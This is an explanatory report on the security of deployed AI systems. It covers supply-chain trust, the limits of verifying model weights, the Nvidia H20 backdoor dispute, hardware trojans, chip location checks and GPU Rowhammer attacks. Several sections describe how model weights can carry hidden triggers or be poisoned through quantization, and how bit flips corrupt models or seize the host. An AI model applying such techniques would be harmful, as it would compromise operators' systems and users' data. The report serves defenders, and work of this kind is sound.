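# Security risks when AI systems are deployed: hardware, software and unauthorised access

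## What a deployed AI system depends on and what it means to verify it

An AI system is deployed when it starts doing real work for people outside the team that built it. Its security then depends on the model, the chips that run it, the firmware and drivers that control those chips, the software that answers requests, the packages from other projects that this software uses, and the keys that control access to any of these. Outside suppliers make most of these components. The suppliers, their components and their build steps form the system's supply chain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a catalogue of more than 1,700 AI risks, groups flaws in AI systems, development toolchains and hardware together as weaknesses that attackers can exploit to gain access, take data or make the system behave unsafely.

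The software supply chain of an AI system is large. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers everything from data collection to serving. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add another 309 million. An operator who chose these projects would therefore also take on nearly four times as much code that they did not choose directly. These figures are only a rough guide to any one deployment, because the stack includes training software that many operators never run, and the count leaves out the further dependencies of components written in C and C++.

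### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance company uses rented servers to run an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model). A claims handler types a question into the company's assistant.

The question goes first to the application, which the company's programmers or a software vendor wrote. The application adds instructions and perhaps retrieved documents, then sends everything on. An attacker who controls the application can read all of this and can rewrite the answer before the claims handler sees it.

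The next component is the gateway, usually an open-source project or a vendor's product, which passes requests to one or more models and holds their API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service on its owner's account, so a thief who takes the keys can run up charges for the company. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that a compromised gateway library also puts malicious code in the path of every request. The gateway's routing settings determine which version of a model answers, so anyone who can edit them can switch the model without changing a model file.

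The inference server loads the weights and produces the answer. Many operators use vLLM, an open-source program. According to *Securing the AI Agent*, a server without authentication lets an attacker consume expensive computing time and steal or poison models, and some related workflow tools let outsiders run their own code on the machine.

The server depends on packages that companies and volunteers write and public indexes distribute. A malicious package runs with the same access as the program that loads it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the main index for the Python language. It had the same name as a genuine component of the nightly builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and the installer gave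 priority to the PyPI copy. The fake package then sent out usernames, environment variables (where programs often keep their keys) and files from the user's home directory.

The driver carries work from the operating system to the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. For an Nvidia accelerator, Nvidia supplies both the driver and the CUDA runtime, the library through which programs use the chip. An attacker who controls this software can expose the weights and every user's prompts in the accelerator's memory. Firmware runs at a lower level than the driver and consists of small programs, supplied by the chip maker or the server manufacturer, that are stored on the device itself. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March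 2026, counts accelerator drivers and firmware as extra attack surface and tells operators to require signed versions of both.

The system also depends on its chip, which one company typically designs and another manufactures. The insurer can't inspect either company's work. Smith and Ingram list hardware Trojans (malicious circuits added during design or production) among the threats to the chip. Such a circuit could leak data or disable the chip while operating below the level of any software that might look for it.

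The chip computes with the model's weights, which the developer trained and a public hub such as Hugging Face probably delivered. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model elsewhere, and anyone who alters the weights can change its answers. The system also depends on other files delivered with the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. Tampering with the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, can change how the system handles dangerous strings.

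If the insurer paid for a commercial model through an API instead, its own list would be shorter. The provider would run the remaining items, and the insurer would not be able to see them.

### What there is to protect

An attack on any of these layers threatens at least one of secrecy, integrity and authorised use. Secrecy means that the weights, the users' prompts and the keys stay private. Integrity means that the right model is running and its answers reach the user unaltered. Authorised use means that only people with permission can run the model, and only for the purposes they are allowed.

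These can fail separately. A thief can copy the weights without affecting the insurer's answers. A tampered model can give wrong answers without leaking anything. Someone with a stolen API key may run up a large bill for the company without reading its data or changing its model. Security guidance usually adds availability, meaning that the system stays up. That matters too, but an outage is easy to notice.

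### Insecure and unverifiable

A part is insecure if it has a flaw that somebody knows about or could find with reasonable effort. An inference server without authentication is an example. The operator can find the flaw in a minute by sending a request without credentials, and fix it by turning authentication on.

A part is unverifiable if no practical test shows whether it has a flaw or a hidden change. Backdoored weights are the clearest example. NCSC-NZ describes a backdoor as a hidden trigger that makes the model behave abnormally when activated and normally the rest of the time. The operator can test the model on a hundred thousand questions, but if none contains the trigger, the results will look like those of a clean model. Most unverifiable parts are probably fine, but the operator can't confirm this for any particular part.

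What can be verified also depends on who is checking. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which presents a design for keeping users' data apart on shared accelerators, lists the software that the design's security depends on. It gives the size of the CUDA driver as 1.4 million lines and that of the CUDA runtime as "unknown". Nvidia's engineers can presumably count and read the runtime's code, but a customer can't. Customers can read open code, but its volume limits how much this helps. The same paper puts vLLM and its dependencies at 3.6 million lines. At 1,000 lines per working day, one reviewer would need about fourteen years to read them, and new versions would keep coming out during that time.

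### The instruments of verification

Since nobody can read everything, operators rely on indirect checks. The simplest is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The hash of a 140-gigabyte weights file is no longer than that of a one-page letter. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern algorithm nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

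To create a digital signature, the publisher signs a hash of the content with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the content has not changed since it was signed, but this check does not assess the content's quality.

Software that checks signatures could itself be compromised, and so could whatever checks that software. This chain of checks ends at a root of trust, a component, usually in hardware, whose correctness every later check takes for granted. One example is the unchangeable code in a chip that checks the firmware's signature at start-up. The *roots of trust* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, says that such components must be secure by design because they are inherently trusted. The *root of trust* entry in AKIT, an Estonian security dictionary, reproduces the definition from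 the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, which says that the component has to behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

Remote attestation uses a root of trust to let a customer check what a machine elsewhere is running. The hardware hashes its current software and settings and signs a report of the hashes with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer checks the signature and compares the report with the expected values. The report can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret.

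Provenance is a signed record of where, how and from what source somebody built a piece of software or a model. A bill of materials (SBOM for software, AI-BOM for AI systems) is a machine-readable list of components. An operator who learns of a flaw in a package can use the list to check whether the system contains that package. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed voluntary minimum contents for AI-BOMs, in seven groups that include models, datasets and infrastructure, with a hash for each model. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, explains that the author's signature assures recipients that they have the list as its author wrote it. A signed list can still be wrong or incomplete, and the document leaves the separate checks for accuracy and completeness out of its scope.

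### Checking a weights file

Suppose the insurer downloads its model from a public hub, and the developer has published a hash of the weights file with a signature. The operator computes the hash of the downloaded copy, compares it with the published one, and uses the developer's public key to check the signature. Everything matches. If the operator got the public key from a trustworthy place, this proves two things:

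- The downloaded file is, bit for bit, the file with the signed hash. Nobody swapped or damaged it on the way.
- Somebody who controlled the developer's private key approved that file.

It leaves three others open:

- The training may not have been harmless. NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures verify integrity only against the source and miss any change made before publication. If the backdoor was there when the developer signed, the signature covers the backdoor too.
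- The signer may not have been honest, or may not have been the developer at all. A thief with the key, or an intruder in the automated system that builds and signs releases, produces signatures that pass. HiddenLayer, a company that sells model-scanning tools, gives the SolarWinds attack as the standard example: backdoored software libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they carried a valid signature.
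- The model in memory an hour later may not match the file. The check covered bytes on a disk at one moment. The inference server then copies the weights into the accelerator's memory, where a fault or an intruder can change them.

Operators may also change the weights deliberately. They often quantize a model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the quantized model usually keeps the original's name although its numerical behaviour differs. An attacker can exploit this step, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which quantization itself triggers malicious behaviour. An operator could therefore verify the file, test the full-precision model, find nothing wrong, and then activate the hidden behaviour by quantizing the model.

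### Four properties that AI systems lack

With ordinary software, a sceptic can check more than the signature by reading the source code, or by rebuilding the program from that source and comparing hashes. If the project supports reproducible builds, the same source built in the same environment gives an identical file, so a mismatch exposes tampering.

Trained weights can't be verified by reading them or by rebuilding them. Reading fails because the weights are billions of numbers, and there is no known way to work out everything the model will do by inspecting them. Rebuilding fails because training is not deterministic. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Accelerators add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can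 vary between runs, and the small differences compound over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs of the same procedure end with different weights and different hashes.

Cesarano and Monperrus call this non-reproducibility inherent, which slightly overstates it, because machine-learning frameworks offer deterministic modes, though these run more slowly. But an outsider would still need the training data and the money for a second full training run, which makes reproducing a large model impractical.

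They derive four properties from these two obstacles that current AI systems fail to provide. Verifiability is the closest of the four to the insurer's problem. It means that anyone who admits a component into a trusted system can independently establish that it is what its producer claims. An attacker who controls a training cluster can produce a poisoned model with a valid provenance record, and retraining on clean machines would not reveal the fraud, because the hashes would differ even without tampering. Relying on provenance therefore means trusting whoever signs the record instead of trusting the file. Their most practical suggestion is to split the pipeline. Anyone can rerun the deterministic steps, such as data preparation and quantization, and compare hashes, so only the training step has to rely on attestation. Hardware-based attestation of that step does not yet exist at the scale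 of the largest training runs.

Versioning lets an operator pin a whole working combination of parts and restore it later. Package managers do this for ordinary software with a lockfile, a list of exact versions. AI systems also have dependencies that a lockfile does not record. An adapter needs the exact base model it was trained on, and a search index works only with the model that encoded its documents. A customer of a commercial API has less control, since the provider may replace the model and the customer has no copy of the old weights to restore.

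When an AI system fails, it often keeps giving plausible but somewhat worse answers, whereas an ordinary program tends to produce an error message that points to the broken part. AI systems therefore lack observability, the ability to detect a change in behaviour and attribute it to a particular component. On one benchmark that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A dashboard that tracks response times and error rates would have shown nothing unusual.

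Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything later made from it. A compiled program has a build record that others can rerun, but a model may descend from several parents through merging or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), and nobody can confirm those steps by inspecting the result. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody could produce a full list of them. Better record formats would help, but model providers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep their models' ancestry private, so Cesarano and Monperrus expect that disclosure will eventually require pressure from regulators or contracts.

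## The dispute over backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chips

The insurer can replace its gateway or its inference server if it stops trusting them, but it mostly has to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about the chip. The Chinese government publicly declined to do that on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The H20 is an accelerator that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with its performance limited to comply with American export rules. A hardware backdoor is a hidden function that gives somebody access or control without the owner's consent.

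### The accusation and the denial

The regulator's statement, which TRT World reported in English, claimed that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". The first claim is true, but it concerns a proposal for future exports. In support of the second, the regulator did not name the experts or provide a circuit, firmware version or test result that others could examine. The CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

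Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control. It later extended the denial to all its GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of accelerator it makes) and to kill switches (functions that disable a chip remotely) in a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

Neither side has published anything that settles the dispute, and no public analysis of the H20 appears to have found a hidden function. The regulator may have treated claims about what Nvidia could build as evidence of what the H20 contained. In May 2025, the sponsors of an American chip-tracking bill had said that the technology already existed. That December, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built software that uses security features of its GPUs to indicate which country a chip is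 running in. The claim about tracking was therefore plausible, but this software was an optional update for customers to install, not a secret function, and it does not support the claim about remote shutdown.

By late 2026 the H20 had become a smaller part of the trade dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Washington licenses the H20 and the more powerful H200 case by case, while Beijing discourages purchases but has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The status of the backdoor allegation has not changed since August 2025.

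### Why a buyer can't settle it

Customers have no practical way to confirm Nvidia's denial, though it may well be true. The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, whose largest chip has about 80 billion transistors. The H20 also contains small processors whose firmware Nvidia distributes only in compiled form.

A buyer can run the chip and compare its results with the expected ones. This finds faults, but it could miss a hidden function that, like a backdoor in a model's weights, activates only on a trigger that no test contains. Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number arriving at one particular circuit. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), and would first have to guess which circuit to test.

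In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan added a hardware trojan to an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The smallest version of their attack takes up about as much room as a single logic gate. It contains a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, then slowly leaks it. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but an attacker can write a program that switches it fast enough. The full capacitor then flips the bit the processor uses to distinguish ordinary programs from the operating system.

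None of the varied benchmark programs the researchers ran triggered the circuit. Design-checking software would also have trouble detecting it, because such software treats wires as carrying zeros and ones and doesn't model charge building up between them. A factory could add the circuit after the designers had finished, so even a complete review of the design files wouldn't find it.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) goes further, describing an attack that adds no transistors or wires. The researchers changed the doping (the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts) of a few existing transistors in a design based on Intel's random-number generator. This could reduce the unpredictability of its output from 128 bits to as few as 32, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. The output still passed the generator's built-in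 self-test and NIST's statistical tests for randomness. The researchers did not manufacture the altered design. A later team showed that an electron microscope can reveal such doping changes, but a buyer would have to take the chip apart to look.

These laboratory demonstrations show that a trojan could go undetected in the tests a customer is likely to run, but they give no reason to think that Nvidia or its manufacturer put one in the H20.

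### What secure boot and measured firmware establish

Firmware is easier to check than circuitry. The standard protection is secure boot, which works as a chain:

1. When the device powers up, a small processor runs code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. This is the root of trust.
2. That code reads the first piece of firmware from storage, hashes it and checks its signature with the manufacturer's public key. The chip keeps a fingerprint of the key in one-time fuses, so an intruder can't substitute another key.
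3. If the signature fails, the device refuses to run the firmware. If it passes, the firmware starts and checks the next piece in the same way.
4. A version counter lets the device reject old firmware that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

Measured boot records what runs but doesn't block it. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the result to a protected register. Software can change the register only by replacing its current value R with H(R ‖ m), the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement m. After three measurements, the register holds H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). If the second stage is malicious, the first has already recorded m₂ before the second runs, and the second can't find later measurements that would restore the expected value. Remote attestation can then report the register's value to the customer.

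Both procedures establish which firmware started but, like the signature on a weights file, they don't show that it is harmless. If Nvidia had hidden a shutdown function in its own signed firmware, secure boot would stop the customer from removing it. Neither procedure detects attacks on firmware that is already running or tests the chip's circuits.

Open designs reduce how much of the chain a customer has to trust without checking. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit engineering company lowRISC developed with partners, is a complete root-of-trust chip with a published design. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a published block that a chip designer can build into a larger processor. Outsiders can read the circuit descriptions and start-up code of both, which they can't do with a closed design. But the published files don't show whether the factory made that circuit.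 An untampered Caliptra block in an accelerator would also measure its firmware correctly but wouldn't detect a trojan elsewhere among the chip's billions of transistors.

### Inspecting chips and their paperwork

A laboratory can compare a finished chip with its design by grinding the chip away layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested this method on four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One group made 40 small changes to the design files, and a second group looked for mismatches between the files and the images. The second group found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, the most modern of the four. It also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough to examine by hand.

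That result is encouraging for someone who has the design files, but Nvidia's customers don't have them. The H20 also has much finer features than any of the four chips. Imaging destroys the sample, so a chip that passes inspection can't be used afterwards.

How well a sample represents the rest of a shipment depends on where the tampering happened. If a fraction p of the chips carries a trojan, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, a buyer who destroys ten chips to inspect them has just under a 10% chance of including a compromised one, and needs about 300 for a 95% chance. If the trojan were in the design, every chip would have it and one sample would be enough, but the buyer would have no clean chip to compare it with.

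Operators can also check a chip's history through supplier audits and custody records. They can buy from authorised sellers, match serial numbers, check the identity certificate inside each device, and require a signed record each time the equipment changes hands. These checks catch counterfeits and unexplained detours, but they can't reveal what a factory did before the record began, and a handler can leave things out. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The trackers were separate devices, so they aren't evidence about the H20's circuits, but they do show that a third party can add hardware in transit without it appearing in the buyer's paperwork.

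### The ordinary firmware risk

An operator worried about hidden functions should probably look first at the baseboard management controller, whose remote control function is documented. Most servers contain one. It is a small separate computer on the main circuit board, with its own processor, firmware and often its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, reinstall its operating system or update its firmware remotely, and it keeps working when the main machine is off. An intruder who takes it over can do all of this too, at a level below any security software on the server.

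In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed a flaw of this kind in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker who could reach the management interface bypass the login. The attacker could then install malicious firmware, damage the hardware or make the server restart endlessly. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025 CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

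This was a programming mistake, not a planted trojan, and operators could deal with it by installing the corrected firmware and keeping management interfaces off the public internet. But AMI's fix had to pass through each server manufacturer before it reached customers, and some operators probably did not know whose software their controller ran.

Secure boot on these controllers has also failed. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described flaws in controllers from Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, that let someone with administrator access install altered firmware. The firmware passed the chip's signature check because the code that decided which parts of the file to check was wrong.

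### Locating a chip by signal delay

The American bill that the CAC alluded to concerns whether a chip is still in the country to which its seller exported it, a narrower question than whether the chip can be trusted. The leading technical method for checking a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which developers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange.

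Suppose a licence covers a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. The server sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs it and the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the challenge left. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal had to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ (300 km/ms × 4 ms) ÷ 2 = 600 km.

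Light in optical fibre is slower, at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the true distance is probably under 400 kilometres. The cautious limit is still 600 kilometres, because a smuggler could use a faster radio link. A reply from Hainan, an island in the far south of China about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip that signed this answer was not in China.

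A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. At 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres from the server, a range that includes Hainan and Hong Kong as well as all of Malaysia. Congested networks and indirect cables add time, and so does computing the signature. Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature adds 150 kilometres to the limit unless the server can safely subtract that time. The method also has less room for error near a border. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* uses Japan and China as its case study. Fukuoka, in western Japan, is less than 900 kilometres from Shanghai, so a landmark server in Fukuoka would need a reply within about 6 milliseconds to rule Shanghai out.

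A smuggler who delays the chip's response only makes the chip look further away. A relay in Johor doesn't help either, because it has to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature. To fake the location, the smuggler would need to extract the chip's private key and put it in a machine in Johor, which could then respond in time. Disconnecting the chip is much easier. Regulators would then have to decide how to treat a chip that doesn't respond, since it might be in China, in storage or broken.

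### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

American officials want such a method because they lose track of chips after export. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, whose team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington compared five kinds of location check. The team judged only physical inspection and timed pings to be accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. No field trial supports this result, and Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations.

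Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, and lets periodic on-site audits count as one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for the visit. That objection seems right. Because audits would count, the Act could also pass without adding any new function to a chip.

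At the start of December 2026, the bill was close to passing. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Nvidia argues that any built-in control is a single point of failure. If the manufacturer can disable a chip, so can anyone who steals the manufacturer's credentials, and a mechanism fixed in hardware is hard to repair. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. The comparison works well against kill switches. It is weaker against a timed ping, which returns a signature and needn't let anyone change anything, though the software that answers pings does give attackers one more thing to probe.

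Supporters reply that they don't want kill switches either. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. However, the clause it quotes provides only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning. It would not stop a manufacturer from choosing to add a kill switch.

It has become harder to argue that tracking chips is infeasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia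 hasn't confirmed his account, but the company's later conduct fits it. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

This changes Nvidia's position somewhat. In its 2025 statement, Nvidia defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", but the software is no longer optional for these customers. The software also gathers more data than a location check needs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* lists power use, temperature and system configuration as well as network delay, all signed with a certificate built into the chip. A foreign customer might reasonably worry about what a rival government could learn from this data.

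Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The check also would not let anyone stop a diverted chip from working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster wants to go further, with a bill planned for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. Whoever issued those licences could presumably also withhold them, which would give an outside party much the same power that the CAC accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20.

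## Memory bit flips on shared Nvidia GPUs

Nobody has found a hidden function in the H20, but researchers have repeatedly shown that a program running on certain other Nvidia cards can change data it has no permission to change. The method, called Rowhammer, exploits the physics of memory chips and needs no backdoor. It also needs no physical access to the machine, unlike TEE.fail, in which attackers attach equipment to the memory. Rowhammer is one way the insurer's weights could change after the downloaded file has passed its checks.

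### How one program flips another's bits

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Reading any part of a row activates the whole row, and each activation makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak a little charge. The chip restores the charge by refreshing every row regularly. GDDR6, the type of memory on the affected cards, does this every 32 milliseconds. A program that activates one row many thousands of times within that period can drain enough charge from a weak cell in a nearby row to flip its bit. Ordinary permission checks don't block this because the program only reads its own data.

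Chip makers have known about the problem for more than a decade. Their main defence, Target Row Refresh, tracks the rows that a program activates most often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the tracker has few slots (apparently 16 on the first Nvidia card that researchers studied), and an attacker can fill them with decoy rows.

Many flips in a model's weights do no noticeable harm, but some bits matter a great deal. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction f. The value is

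± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + f).

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14, which is 01110 in binary, and f = 0. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the first bit of the exponent turns 01110 into 11110, so E becomes 30 and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the results, so this one term can outweigh all the others, and later layers carry the error forward. An attacker has many targets, because the first exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that covers nearly all the weights in a typical model.

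Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. In *GPUHammer* they report only eight flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip, each with its own rows). One flip was enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, about the same as guessing at random among 1,000 categories. The attack applies when several users' programs take turns on one card, which is called time-slicing.

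An operator would probably notice a model that was always wrong. Nvidia still advised customers to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Error correction stopped this attack, but on these cards it uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

### From wrong answers to control of the machine

In April 2026, researchers disclosed three attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that targeted page tables instead of weights. Each program on a GPU has its own set of memory addresses, and a page table translates them into physical locations. A program can't reach a location that its table doesn't list, which keeps users out of each other's memory. Nvidia GPUs store these tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can change them too.

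Suppose an entry in the attacker's table points to page 1,000, which is 01111101000 in binary. Flipping the first bit adds 1,024, so the entry points to page 2,024. If the attacker has arranged for that page to hold another part of the same table, the attacker's program can edit its own translations and point them anywhere in the card's memory, including other users' data.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access to steal secret keys from a program using one of Nvidia's cryptography libraries. They recovered the key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although it stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each time. They also copied a language model's weights. In another experiment, they changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. This cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% without changing their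 weights.

All three attacks could also reach the host, the computer containing the card, because a page-table entry can point to the host's main memory. The usual barrier is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the host only if the IOMMU is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes off as the default BIOS setting.

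The GPUBreach attack works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU must let the card access some buffers that it uses to communicate with its driver, and the driver did not check all the values it read from them. A false message length made the driver write past the end of one of its own buffers. The researchers used this to gain root access (full administrative control) on the host.

*GeForge* reported 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000, though reports differ over which paper these counts come from. Schneier on Security and Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* both attribute them to *GeForge*, and Wan's *GeForge* slides list the RTX 3060 as the model that the paper added to those already attacked. *GPUHammer* can't be the source of either count, since it reported eight flips in total.

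The GDDRHammer team tested 25 GDDR6 cards. On their shared site, *GPU Memory Exploits*, the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams describe the bit flips as widespread. They recommend error correction only as a temporary solution, because Rowhammer attacks had already defeated it on ordinary computer memory.

### GPUThor

None of these attacks worked with error correction on, because the flips were too sparse for several to land in the same small block of data. The Toronto group overcame this in August 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off on four workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

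The gain came from activating the attacking row more often. The GPUHammer pattern activated it once in each interval of about 1.9 microseconds between refresh commands, or about 17,000 times in 32 milliseconds. That is not far above the 12,300 activations that the weakest cell in the tests needed to flip. Sending requests more often may not help, because a GPU can merge repeated requests for one row into a single activation. Lin and colleagues found requests that the GPU does not merge. They also found that Target Row Refresh seems to act only about once every 72 intervals, which leaves time for heavier hammering between those actions. Their pattern reaches about 110,000 activations in 32 milliseconds.

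They compare the attacks' published flip rates on the RTX A6000 with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Control of the host |
|---|---:|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Not shown |
| GeForge | 18 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Even with the IOMMU on |

The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor still produced 143 times more flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times more on the A6000. On the A6000, the time needed to find a usable flip and take over the page tables fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

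### How three flips defeat error correction

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the memory controller check whether data has changed. Nvidia's version can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. A toy code with the same abilities stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

- One flip gives 0001. Three of the four copies are still 0, so the controller restores 0000.
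- Two flips give 0011. The controller can tell that something is wrong but not which value is right, so it reports an error.
- Three flips give 0111. This looks exactly like 1111 with one flip, so the controller "corrects" it to 1111 and counts a successful repair.

Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that it uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which takes far less memory than storing everything four times. But it can fail in the same way. In one case three bits flipped, and the card changed a fourth bit and recorded the error as corrected.

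The researchers could test their attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which they ran themselves. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider did not let customers enable ECC. In four of the A6000's banks, the attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, as well as the one silent error.

Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The attack caused about one error an hour, and the researchers estimate that this would take a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also replaces the damaged memory row with a spare after each error. After nine errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card reported a failure that makes it eligible for replacement under warranty.

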